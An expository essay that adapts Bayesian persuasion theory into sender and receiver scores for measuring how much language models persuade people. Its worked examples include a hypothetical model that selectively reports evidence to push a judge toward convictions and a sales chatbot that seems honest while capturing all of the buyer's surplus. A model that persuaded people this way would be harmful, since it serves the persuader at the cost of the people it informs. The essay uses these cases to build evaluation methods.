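# Measuring the persuasion uplift of language models with the value of information from Bayesian persuasion

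## How economists model and value persuasion by information

Language models are computer programs that write text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. People ask them for facts and advice, and the answers can change what people believe and do. Researchers want to measure that influence. Suppose an experiment finds that ten more people in a hundred chose some option after talking with a model. This result doesn't show how many people a perfect persuader could have convinced, or whether those ten people were better off.

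Economic theory treats persuasion as a choice about what evidence another party will see, and it includes a formula for the most that such a choice can achieve. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, put the theory into the form that most economists now use. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. "Persuasion" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Kamenica (2019), in the review *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, explains that one can also influence people by paying or threatening them, or by making an action easier. The theory covers only what information alone can do to someone who reasons correctly.

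### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. The prosecutor is the *sender*, who chooses what information to reveal, and the judge is the *receiver*, who sees the information and then acts. The *state* is whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Neither party knows the state at first, but they share a *prior*, the probability they give to guilt before seeing any evidence, of 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if her belief in guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and, by assumption, convicts. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

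The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. He cannot lie about the outcome, because the law obliges him to report it in full. In the model, an investigation is a *signal*, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. The judge knows this rule, sees the message, and uses Bayes' rule to reach a *posterior*, her probability of guilt after the evidence.

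With no investigation, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and she always acquits. A perfectly informative investigation leads her to convict all of the guilty and none of the innocent, so she convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can double that rate to 60 percent.

Suppose the investigation ends in one of two messages, "guilty" or "innocent". Let x be the probability of the message "guilty" when the defendant is guilty, and y the probability of that same message when the defendant is innocent. The message then appears with probability 0.3x + 0.7y, and after seeing it the judge's belief in guilt is

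0.3x / (0.3x + 0.7y).

She convicts if this is at least 0.5, which simplifies to 0.7y ≤ 0.3x. The prosecutor maximizes 0.3x + 0.7y within that limit. Raising x makes the message "guilty" both more frequent and more convincing, so he sets x = 1, which means the guilty always produce that message. The limit on y is then 3/7, so he sets y = 3/7. The probability of conviction is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

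Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor chose this investigation to get convictions. Given what she has seen, convicting is still as good a choice as acquitting. She acquits the other 40, all of whom are innocent.

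Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both parts of this pattern hold quite generally. When the receiver takes the action that the sender likes least, she is certain that it is the right one. When she takes an action he prefers, she is typically indifferent between it and another action. A prosecutor who leaves the judge firmly convinced of guilt gets fewer convictions than he could, because he could add a few more innocent defendants to the pool and she would still convict.

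### Why posteriors average to the prior

The judge ends at a belief of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at a belief of 0 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. The average posterior always equals the prior. The probability of a message times the posterior that follows it is the probability that the message appears *and* the defendant is guilty. Adding these products over all the messages gives the probability that the defendant is guilty, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* if its average equals the prior.

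So no investigation can raise a Bayesian judge's belief in guilt on average. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident of guilt, she should already be more confident. A single message can still change her belief a lot, provided that the other messages she might have seen would have moved it in the opposite direction. The prosecutor benefits from this spread in her beliefs. She acquits at both 0.3 and 0, so he loses nothing when her belief falls to 0, and the possibility of that fall allows other messages to raise her belief to 0.5, where she convicts.

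Bayes plausibility is also the only restriction that Bayes' rule puts on the prosecutor. For any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it. In that signal, the probability of a message in a given state equals the posterior on that state after the message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior on that state. For the message "guilty" and an innocent defendant, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before. The prosecutor can therefore choose a distribution of posteriors directly, without working out which subpoenas or forensic tests would produce it.

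### Concavification

That simplification lets us solve the problem with a drawing. Let μ be the judge's belief in guilt and v(μ) the prosecutor's payoff at that belief. The graph of v is a single step, with v equal to 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher.

A signal with two messages corresponds to two points on this graph, one for each posterior. Its average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining them. The prosecutor wants the pair whose line is highest at the prior of 0.3. The best line runs from (0, 0) to the corner of the step at (0.5, 1). Its slope is 2, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

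*Concavification* does the same for every prior at once. Imagine a string pulled tight over the top of the graph, so that it touches the peaks and bridges the gaps. The string traces the smallest concave function lying on or above v, where "concave" means that the curve never dips below a straight line between two of its own points. In symbols, with μ₀ for the prior, μₛ for the posterior after message s and λₛ for the probability of that message,

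V(μ₀) = max Σ λₛ v(μₛ), subject to Σ λₛ μₛ = μ₀.

The condition on the right is Bayes plausibility. In the courtroom example, V(μ) equals 2μ for beliefs up to 0.5 and 1 for higher beliefs, so V(0.3) = 0.6.

The *value of persuasion* is V(μ₀) − v(μ₀), the sender's payoff from the best possible signal minus the payoff from revealing nothing. In the example it is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. It depends heavily on the receiver's prior. It is 0.2 at a prior of 0.1 and 0.98 at 0.49, but it drops to zero at 0.5 because the judge then convicts without a signal. A low value can therefore mean that the receiver is hard to persuade or that she already agrees.

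The shape of v matters just as much. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with a concave payoff, including a linear one, cannot gain from any signal, while one with a strictly convex payoff does best by revealing everything. If the prosecutor's reward rose in proportion to the judge's belief and did not depend on her verdict, the value of persuasion would be zero at every prior. His gain in the original example comes entirely from the jump in his payoff when her belief reaches 0.5.

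With two or three states, one can read the sender's maximum off a graph. Larger problems are harder, and Kamenica's review cites a proof that computing the maximum exactly is intractable in general.

The construction predates its use in persuasion, and Kamenica traces it to the Cold War, when the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired a group of game theorists that included Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. One worry was that American tactics at a series of arms talks might reveal facts about the American arsenal. In 1966 Aumann and Maschler modelled this as an infinitely repeated game between two players, only one of whom knows which of two games they are playing. The informed player wants to use this knowledge, but doing so reveals it to the opponent. Renault (2008), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives an example in which the two games are equally likely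 at the start. The informed player can secure a long-run average payoff of 0 by revealing either everything or nothing. Revealing just enough to move the opponent's belief from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4 raises the average to 1, which is the value of the concavified payoff at 1/2.

### Commitment

The prosecutor's result depends on *commitment*, meaning that the sender commits to a signal, and the receiver knows which one, before anyone learns the state. In Kamenica's description, the sender first chooses the signal and the receiver observes the choice. Chance then determines the state, followed by the message. Finally, the receiver sees the message and acts.

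The prosecutor's gain depends on commitment. Suppose he learned privately whether the defendant was guilty and could then say whatever he liked. He would say "guilty" every time. The judge, knowing this, would learn nothing from the word, still put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and acquit. The prosecutor's gain would fall from 0.6 to 0. Under commitment, the message "guilty" is informative because the investigation clears 40 of every 100 defendants.

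Some institutions come close to this. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals require researchers to register the design of a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. A school can fix a grading policy that employers know about. Kamenica also reviews Edward Lazear's model of speed traps, in which the police are the sender and choose how predictable their patrols will be. Suppose, for illustration, that ten police officers can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and that the fine is five times what a driver gains by speeding over a mile. Drivers obey the limit wherever the chance of meeting an officer is at least one in five. If the officers spread themselves at random over the whole road, the chance is one in ten and everybody speeds. If they announce their exact positions, drivers slow down for ten miles. If they announce that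 they will patrol at random within one particular 50-mile stretch, drivers slow down for all 50.

Many senders cannot make such a promise, but the calculation is still useful for them. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender's gain under commitment is at least as large as the gain in any other communication game between the same two parties. So if the receiver is Bayesian, a sender who can lie, or who can decide what to reveal after seeing the evidence, gains at most the value of persuasion.

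### What information is worth to the person who decides

So far we have valued a signal by the sender's payoff, but statisticians had already asked what it is worth to the person who uses it. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person who has the first can match any expected loss achievable with the second. He proved that this holds whenever adding random noise to the results of the first experiment can reproduce the second. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a general proof that the two conditions are equivalent. The prosecutor's investigation is a perfect investigation with noise that mislabels three in seven innocent defendants as guilty. By Blackwell's result, a receiver can't expect to make better decisions with it than with the perfect investigation.

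The *value of information* puts a number on this. It is the rise in a decision-maker's own expected payoff from having a signal and using it optimally. Let U(μ) be the best expected payoff she can get at belief μ. As De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, writes it, in slightly different notation, the value of a signal is

Σ λₛ U(μₛ) − U(μ₀).

A buyer is considering a used car and thinks it is sound with probability 0.4. Buying it gains the buyer $5,000 if it is sound and loses $5,000 if it is faulty. The expected payoff of buying now is −$1,000, so the best choice is to walk away with nothing. A mechanic who always diagnoses correctly would let the buyer purchase only sound cars, so the inspection is worth 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,000. An inspection by a lenient mechanic who passes every sound car and half of the faulty ones is worth 0.4 × $5,000 − 0.3 × $5,000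 = $500.

For a Bayesian, the value of information is never negative, because one can always ignore the mechanic. The expected payoff of each action is a straight line in μ. U is the highest of these lines at each belief, which makes it convex, so spreading beliefs out around the prior can raise the average of U but never lower it. This guarantee does not hold for people who misread evidence. The size of the value depends on the decision. De Lara proves that one person values every possible signal at least as highly as another does only if the first person's problem amounts to the second's plus a separate, unrelated decision. This condition is demanding, so two people facing different choices will often disagree about which of two signals is worth more.

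The sender's gain and the receiver's gain come from different payoff functions, so one can be large while the other is zero. For example, the prosecutor's best signal is worth 0.6 to him and nothing to the judge.

### Persuasion uplift

*Persuasion uplift* is the change in an outcome that a language model's messages cause, relative to a stated alternative. If 40% of people buy a product with no message, 52% after talking with a human adviser and 55% after talking with a model, the model's uplift is 15 percentage points relative to no message and 3 relative to the adviser.

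"Uplift" is an awkward word for this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments that randomly assign who gets access to AI, uses "treatment effect" as its main label instead. One objection it gives to "uplift" is that organisations use the word for different things. The UK's AI Safety Institute has used it in connection with help for people who intend harm, and OpenAI for differences between versions of a model. The more serious objection is that "uplift" implies an improvement, while access to AI may also leave people's performance unchanged or make it worse. "Treatment effect" doesn't imply a direction. Persuasion uplift, as defined above, can also be negative.

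The uplift from persuasion also depends on whose payoff is measured. A car seller who deploys a chatbot gains from every extra sale, but the buyers gain only to the extent that the extra cars are sound. The *sender-side gain* is the uplift in the sender's payoff, and the *receiver-side gain* is the uplift in the receiver's.

An experiment can measure uplift in either unit. The theory adds the maximum the sender can achieve and, through the value of information, what the receiver gets. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) already applies V(μ₀) − v(μ₀) to language models, calling it optimal persuasion gains. It is harder to say whether this quantity can serve as a yardstick, because it would have to indicate how much of the possible influence over real people a model achieves, and whether that influence benefits the persuader or the person persuaded.

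## Turning the value of persuasion into a score for a language model

An uplift of 15 percentage points may be nearly all that information could have achieved with a group of people, or only a small part of it. Dividing the uplift by the value of persuasion shows which. The reader's gain from the messages also has a maximum, which is what she would gain by learning the truth before she acts.

### Three scores

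The *sender score* is the share of the value of persuasion that a language model captures for its sender:

sender score = (sender's payoff with the model − v(μ₀)) / (V(μ₀) − v(μ₀)).

As before, v(μ₀) is the sender's payoff from revealing nothing, and V(μ₀) is the payoff from the best possible signal. A model that does no better than revealing nothing scores 0, and one that matches the best signal scores 1. Cheng and You report their results as shares of the whole rating scale, not of this maximum.

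The *receiver score* does the same for the other party:

receiver score = (receiver's payoff with the model − U(μ₀)) / (F(μ₀) − U(μ₀)).

U(μ₀) is the most she can expect when she acts on her prior alone, and F(μ₀) is what she could expect if she always learned the state first. The denominator is therefore the value of full information. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* defines a score of this kind for weather forecasts, called "relative value", as the money a user saves by acting on the forecast divided by the money the user would save with perfect forecasts. Both savings are measured against what the user would spend knowing only how often the bad weather occurs.

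The *adviser gain* replaces silence with some other source of advice, such as a human expert or an older model:

adviser gain = payoff with the model − payoff with the adviser.

One can calculate it for the sender or the receiver. I leave it as a difference rather than a share of a maximum because it is often negative, and a negative share is hard to interpret.

### A perfect persuader can leave the receiver no better off

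In the prosecutor example, the prosecutor's payoff is the conviction rate and the judge's is the rate of correct verdicts. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge's payoff unchanged at 70 correct verdicts in 100. She is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants with that investigation, and about all 70 innocent defendants with none.

| Investigation | Conviction rate | Right verdicts | Sender score | Receiver score |
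|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Fully informative | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The prosecutor's investigation would score higher than the fully informative one if an experimenter counted only convictions, and the same as silence if the experimenter counted only correct verdicts.

The judge's score of zero is an instance of a general result. Ichihashi (2019), in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, proves that if the receiver chooses between two actions and the sender prefers the same one in every state, the receiver does exactly as well as she would with no information. Many commercial uses of a chatbot resemble this case, since a shop usually wants the sale whether or not the product suits the customer. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a firm decides how much a customer can learn before buying. The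 firm does best by telling some customers frankly that the product is not for them, which makes the remaining customers just willing to buy, and the firm takes all of the surplus. A chatbot that followed this policy would sometimes advise against a purchase and would probably seem honest to its users, but its receiver score would still be zero.

The score could not fall below zero if customers were Bayesian and understood the policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

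The two scores coincide when the parties share a payoff. Suppose the prosecutor also wants right verdicts. His payoff at each belief is then the judge's own, U(μ), which is convex. The lowest concave curve above a convex one is the straight line between its endpoints, where the judge is certain of the state. The height of that line at the prior is her expected payoff when she learns the state every time. So

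V(μ₀) − v(μ₀) = F(μ₀) − U(μ₀).

U is 1 at beliefs of 0 and 1, and 0.7 at the prior of 0.3, so the value of persuasion and the value of full information are both 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The same argument works with more than two states.

A shared payoff is enough to make the sender want full disclosure, but it isn't necessary. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a politician who wants to choose the socially best policy, a number between 0 and 1, and a lobbying group that can pay for a study of what that policy is. The group's favourite policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed extreme one. If the weight on the socially best policy is above one half, the group does best to fund a study that reveals everything, and both scores are 1. If the weight is below one half, the group does best to fund nothing, so the value of persuasion is zero and the sender score has no meaning. Both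 results depend on how much the group's favourite policy changes with the facts, not on the position of the extreme policy.

So the sender score alone does not show whether the receiver benefits. Interpreting it requires knowing what the sender wants, and it is safer to measure the receiver's payoff directly.

### When the model does not know the state

The ceiling of 0.6 assumes that the prosecutor could find out for certain who is guilty. A language model that reads a case file can't, so scoring it against 0.6 would count its lack of information as poor persuasion. Kamenica's remedy is to redefine the state as the result of the most informative signal the sender could produce. The ceiling is then the best that anyone could do with that information.

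Suppose the model reads the file correctly 80% of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike. Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent. The model's reading is "guilty" for 240 of the guilty and 140 of the innocent, 380 in all. If the model reports its reading honestly, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty is 240/380, or about 0.63, after a report of "guilty", and she convicts. After "innocent" it is 60/620, or about 0.10, and she acquits. Her verdicts are right for 240 + 560 = 800 defendants, an accuracy of 0.8.

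A model can get more convictions by saying "guilty" for all 380 and for a random fifth of the other 620. This adds 124 people, 12 of them guilty and 112 innocent. The judge now hears "guilty" for 504 defendants, and exactly half of them are guilty, so she is still willing to convict. Adding any more would push her belief in their guilt below 0.5, so the highest possible conviction rate is 0.504.

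The manipulative model scores 1 against this ceiling. It would score 0.84 against a ceiling of 0.6, which would wrongly suggest that it could have done better. The judge's accuracy is back at 0.7, as Ichihashi's result requires.

The corrected ceiling falls as the model becomes less accurate, and the fall can be abrupt. With the same prior, the ceiling is 0.56 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.42 for one that is right 70% of the time. Below 70% it drops to zero, because even an honest report of guilt no longer raises the judge's probability of guilt to 0.5. A small error in estimating the model's accuracy can therefore make the sender score badly wrong. It would be sensible to measure accuracy separately, on the same cases and with no instruction to persuade, and to report the score for a range of accuracies.

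The receiver's score has two reasonable denominators. The honest model raises the judge's accuracy by 0.1 out of a possible 0.3, which gives a score of one third. This score is the better measure of how much the judge has gained. Dividing instead by the value of the model's own information gives a score of 1, because the model has passed on all of that information, and this is the better measure of candour.

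If the model is honest, the receiver does at least as well when it is better informed. A self-interested sender can do the receiver more good by knowing less, as Ichihashi shows in an example with three equally likely states. Accepting an offer gains the receiver 1 in state A and loses her 1 in states B and C. The sender gains 1 from acceptance in A and B, and loses 1 in C. If he knows the state, he recommends acceptance in both A and B, which earns him 2/3 on average and her nothing. If a regulator lets him find out only whether the state is A, he recommends acceptance in A alone, and each of them earns 1/3 on average. Ichihashi has in mind online sellers and the browsing histories they collect. Such restrictions can help only where the two parties' interests partly agree, so they do nothing for a receiver whose sender wants the same action in every state.

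The receiver score also depends on the receiver's stakes. The honest model with 80% accuracy scores one third for a judge who convicts at beliefs above 0.5. It scores 0.6 for a judge who minds wrongful acquittals more and convicts above 0.3. It scores zero for a cautious judge who convicts only above 0.65, because its reports never raise her belief that high. Richardson found the same pattern in five-day rain forecasts, using an example in which users can either pay for protection or risk a larger loss. Users whose protection cost about 0.3 of the loss got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those whose protection cost more than 0.6 or less than 0.2 of the loss got none. A single receiver score for a language model is therefore an average over some population of users, and that population needs to be described alongside the score.

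All these figures assume that the receiver makes the best use of what she hears. Suppose a real judge disregards the honest model in a random half of cases and acquits. Her accuracy is then 0.75, and the receiver score falls from one third to one sixth. The score is now the value of the model's advice (one third of the value of full information) multiplied by the share of that value she obtained (one half). Separating these two factors shows whether to improve the model or the way people use it. *What is the true value of forecasts?* makes a related correction to Richardson's measure by assuming that users learn from experience whether following a forecast benefits them, rather than understanding perfectly how good it is. This lowers the value they obtain, especially for forecasts of middling skill and for users with intermediate ratios of cost to loss.

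### Choosing the baseline

Silence is rarely the realistic alternative to a chatbot. Suppose that the judge has a clerk who gives honest advice and is right 80% of the time in each state. With the clerk, the conviction rate is 0.38 and the judge's accuracy is 0.8. If a fully informed persuader replaces the clerk, the conviction rate rises by 0.22 and accuracy falls by 0.1, whereas the same persuader does not lower accuracy relative to silence. If a fully informative adviser replaces the clerk, accuracy rises by 0.2 and the conviction rate falls by 0.08, which is a loss for the prosecutor.

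The results change again if the clerk stays and both the judge and the prosecutor see the clerk's report before the prosecutor designs his investigation. When the clerk says "guilty", the judge already convicts, so the prosecutor does not investigate further. The clerk clears 620 of 1,000 defendants. Of those 620, 60 are guilty, and the prosecutor can get them convicted along with 60 innocent defendants. This raises the conviction rate from 0.38 to 0.50, whereas the prosecutor could reach 0.6 without the honest clerk. The judge's accuracy stays at 0.8, so the judge keeps the full gain from the clerk's report.

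A disclosure law would work the same way if it forced the prosecutor to show the judge an equally accurate test. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) treats persuasion in which legal requirements set a minimum on how informative the signal must be and the cost of providing information sets a maximum. An evaluator who ignores such limits will use the wrong ceiling.

It therefore matters whether the model replaces the existing advice or is added to it, and studies of AI-assisted decisions have made this choice differently. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures what a signal adds to the decisions people already make. It subtracts the payoff of an ideal Bayesian who sees only the human decisions from the payoff of one who also sees the signal. If the difference is small, either the signal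 has little to do with the state or people have already used the information in it. The difference is an upper limit on how much the signal could improve decisions, however people actually make them.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a stricter baseline for people who see a machine's recommendation: the payoff from always following the human or always following the machine, whichever is higher. Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone, the machine 80%, and people with the machine 78%. The machine has helped these people by 8 percentage points, but they would have gained another 2 by always following it. The 8-point gain matters to a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge, while the 2-point shortfall matters to one that could automate the decision.

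A related error arises when people do worse than they could using only their prior. If judges convicted half of all defendants at random, they would be right half of the time, though acquitting everybody would make them right 70% of the time. A perfect adviser would raise their accuracy by 0.5. Dividing this by the value of full information, 0.3, gives an impossible-looking receiver score of 1.67. The numerator and denominator need the same baseline, so if the numerator starts from the performance of an untreated control group, the denominator should too.

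Economists who study real campaigns have their own way to adjust for the baseline. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, report results as a *persuasion rate*, the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded. It is

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀),

where y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action, e_T and e_C the shares that receive the message, and y₀ the share that would act without any message. In their example, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group received it and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

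The persuasion rate and the sender score both allow for people who already agree, but the persuasion rate compares the result with winning over everybody else, while the sender score compares it with the most that information could achieve with rational people who hold the given prior. The prosecutor's best investigation has a persuasion rate of 60% at a prior of 0.3 and only 20% at a prior of 0.1, but its sender score is 1 in both cases. An advantage of the persuasion rate is that one can compute it without knowing anybody's beliefs or payoffs.

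The persuasion rate requires an assumption about people whom the message puts off. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, define the rate as the probability that a person would act with the message, given that she would not act without it. Researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without the message. The formula above gives the exact rate if the message never dissuades anybody, and a lower bound otherwise. Suppose 40% of a shop's customers buy with no message and 55% buy after talking with a model. The lower bound is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The upper bound is 0.55/0.60, or about 92%, which would mean that all the original buyers changed their minds and nearly everybody else bought. Jun and Lee think it plausible to rule out such backlash because persuasive messages push in one direction. That is reasonable for an advertisement, but an honest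 chatbot will talk some people out of buying simply by informing them, so it is often right to report both bounds for chatbots.

### Outcomes that are linear in belief

Many persuasion experiments measure the average change in people's attitudes, which no choice of baseline can convert into a sender score. If the outcome is the probability a person assigns to a claim, and the sender wants that probability to be high, the sender's payoff is linear in the person's belief. The value of persuasion is then zero at every prior, so computing the sender score would require dividing by zero.

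Bayes plausibility holds whatever the model writes, so a shift in average belief cannot be expressed as a fraction of any Bayesian maximum. If an experiment finds a shift too large to be chance, at least one assumption of the theory failed in that experiment.

This failure can occur even when everyone reasons perfectly, because Bayes plausibility averages over true and false claims in the proportions that the receiver expects. Suppose people give a probability of 0.3 to each of 100 claims, and 50 of the claims are true. If a model conclusively proves or disproves each claim, the average belief moves from 0.3 to 0.5. People's priors were too low for this set of claims. They were not *calibrated*, meaning that claims rated at 0.3 did not turn out to be true 30% of the time. An experimenter who has the model argue only for true claims will see even larger shifts among rational people.

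*Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows how much a disagreement about priors changes the theory. In its example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals his expectation of its benefit, which can be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so his effort is initially 1.7. If they shared a prior, no pilot study could raise average effort. But suppose the politician commissions a study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. The bureaucrat's effort falls to 1.5 if it is and rises to about 1.83 if it isn't. The politician gives the second result a probability of 0.9 and so expects an average effort of 1.8, although the average under the bureaucrat's probabilities is still 1.7.

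Although the bureaucrat was already more optimistic than the politician, the politician could still expect to gain by showing him evidence. Alonso and Câmara prove that when there are three or more states and the receiver's action equals his expectation, the sender can expect such a gain for almost any pair of differing priors. If the politician's probabilities are correct, accurate information and a reader who applies Bayes' rule would produce a real average shift of 0.1 over many repetitions of the pilot.

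### The ceiling on a seven-point scale

Rating scales are a partial exception, because people have to round their answers. For a scale from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"), a short calculation gives the most that a Bayesian's average answer can move under these assumptions. The claim is either false, in which case the right answer is 1, or true, in which case it is 7. The person loses the square of the distance between her answer and the right one. Her prior is calibrated, she updates by Bayes' rule, and she rounds up when she is halfway between two points. The sender wants her average answer to be as high as possible.

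With squared loss, her best answer at belief μ is the whole point nearest her expected position, 1 + 6μ. At a prior of 0.4 her expected position is 3.4, so she answers 3. The sender's best signal raises her belief to 5/12 with probability 0.9 and lowers it to 1/4 with probability 0.1. She answers 4 at 5/12, where her expected position is 3.5, and still answers 3 at 1/4, where it is 2.5. Her average answer is 3.9, a gain of 0.9.

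No signal can move the average by a full point. Her expected position stays the same on average, by Bayes plausibility. Before the message, her answer was less than half a point below that position or else at or above it, apart from exact ties, which she rounds up. After the message, her answers can be at most half a point above it on average. The gain is therefore always less than

0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

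This argument does not depend on the number of states, so the bound also holds for claims that can be partly true, as long as the person reports the scale point nearest to her expected position.

The exact ceiling is below 1 and depends heavily on the prior. It is 0.9 at a prior of 0.40, 0.02 at 0.42 and 0.5 at 0.50. For people whose priors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it averages 11/24, a little under half a point. The gain comes entirely from rounding, so a finer scale shrinks it. On a slider with whole numbers from 0 to 100, the average answer can move by less than one point. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the gain from persuasion can become arbitrarily small as the receiver's set of actions grows. A sender score on such a scale would mostly measure how well the model exploits rounding, so the bound is more useful as a test of whether the Bayesian account fits the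 data.

The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption of squared loss. If the person instead loses the plain distance between her answer and the right one, she does best to answer 1 at any belief below 0.5 and 7 at any belief above it. She is then in the judge's position with six points at stake, and at a prior of 0.4 the ceiling is 4.8 points instead of 0.9. Cheng and You describe their receiver as minimising an expected loss, so their ceiling also depends heavily on which loss is used. The data can help to choose between the two losses. A person with only two states in mind and plain-distance loss would almost never answer 3 or 5, so many middling answers before the conversation would be evidence against that assumption.

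If squared loss fits and a model still moves the average answer by two points, the reason is that the people in the experiment differ from the people in the calculation, not that the model has beaten the best possible persuader. The two groups could differ in several ways.

The participants' priors may be miscalibrated. A person who gives a true claim a probability of 0.3 starts at 3, and conclusive evidence moves her to 7, a four-point shift that improves her beliefs. Participants may also not follow Bayes' rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes how the sender's maximum changes when the receiver systematically distorts the correct posterior, so a shift above the Bayesian ceiling can still be within the ceiling for the actual participants.

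The messages may also have changed what people want without changing their beliefs about the facts. DellaVigna and Gentzkow distinguish models in which persuasion changes beliefs from models in which it changes preferences, and they count both as persuasion. They describe a field experiment that randomly varied a South African lender's mailed loan offers. The picture in the mailing had a large effect on how many people took a loan, though a picture gives little information about whether the loan is a good one. This explanation is especially plausible for answers on a scale of support, because supporting a policy depends partly on values and there may be no right answer for the evidence to reveal.

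An experimenter can separate these explanations to some extent. They can remove most of the effect of miscalibrated priors by choosing factual claims that are true about as often as participants expect. They can also ask participants for probabilities as well as support, to see whether beliefs changed. If support rises but the probabilities do not change, a change in preferences is the more likely cause. If the average probability rises on a calibrated set of claims, people are misreading the evidence, and the Bayesian ceiling does not apply to them.

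## The most a persuader can gain from people who misread evidence

People who misread evidence may do so in a predictable way. A sender who knows the pattern can plan around it, and the most he can gain may be higher or lower than if they were Bayesian. Concavification can often find this maximum, as *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows for a large family of mistakes.

### Redrawing the payoff function

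Suppose the receiver's belief after any message is a fixed function of the belief that Bayes' rule would have given her. This *distortion function*, D, may depend on her prior but not on the signal that produced the message. The sender still chooses a distribution of correct posteriors that averages to the prior. Only his payoff at each correct posterior ν changes, because the receiver now acts on D(ν). If he cares only about her action, his best payoff is

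V(μ₀) = max Σ λₛ v(D(νₛ)), subject to Σ λₛ νₛ = μ₀.

This is the earlier formula with v(D(ν)) in place of v(ν), so the sender now takes the concave envelope of v(D(ν)).

Take a judge who moves only a fraction a of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, a habit that psychologists call conservatism. With a prior of 0.3, her belief is 0.3 + a(ν − 0.3). She convicts when this reaches 0.5, which requires

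ν ≥ 0.3 + 0.2/a.

The prosecutor's payoff is still a single step, but the step is further to the right. The best conviction rate is now 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2/a), which is the height at the prior of the string from the origin to the step's corner. If a is 0.5, the evidence must justify a belief of 0.7 before the judge convicts. Out of every 100 defendants, the best investigation then returns "guilty" for the 30 who are guilty and only 13 who are innocent. If a is 2/7, the judge convicts only on proof, so only the 30 guilty defendants are convicted. Below 2/7, even proof of guilt leaves her belief under 0.5, so the rate drops from 0.3 to zero.

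Economists more often use a rule that David Grether proposed in 1980. It is easiest to write in odds, meaning the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence:

odds after the message = (prior odds)^p × (likelihood ratio)^q.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. Bayes' rule is the case where p = q = 1. A person with p below 1 gives too little weight to how common guilt was to begin with, which is called *base-rate neglect*. A person with q below 1 underreacts to the message, and one with q above 1 overreacts.

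A judge with p = 0.5 and q = 1 replaces the prior odds of guilt, 3/7 or 0.43, with their square root, 0.65. She therefore convicts when the likelihood ratio is at least 1.53, whereas a Bayesian needs 2.33. The prosecutor can return "guilty" for 65% of innocent defendants, which raises the conviction rate to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.76.

| Judge | Correct posterior at which she convicts | Best conviction rate |
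|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Moves 70% of the way (a = 0.7) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Moves half of the way (a = 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Moves a quarter of the way (a = 0.25) | never convicts | 0 |
| Underreacts by Grether's rule (q = 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Underreacts more strongly (q = 0.25) | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Neglects the base rate (p = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Overreacts (q = 2) | 0.40 | 0.76 |

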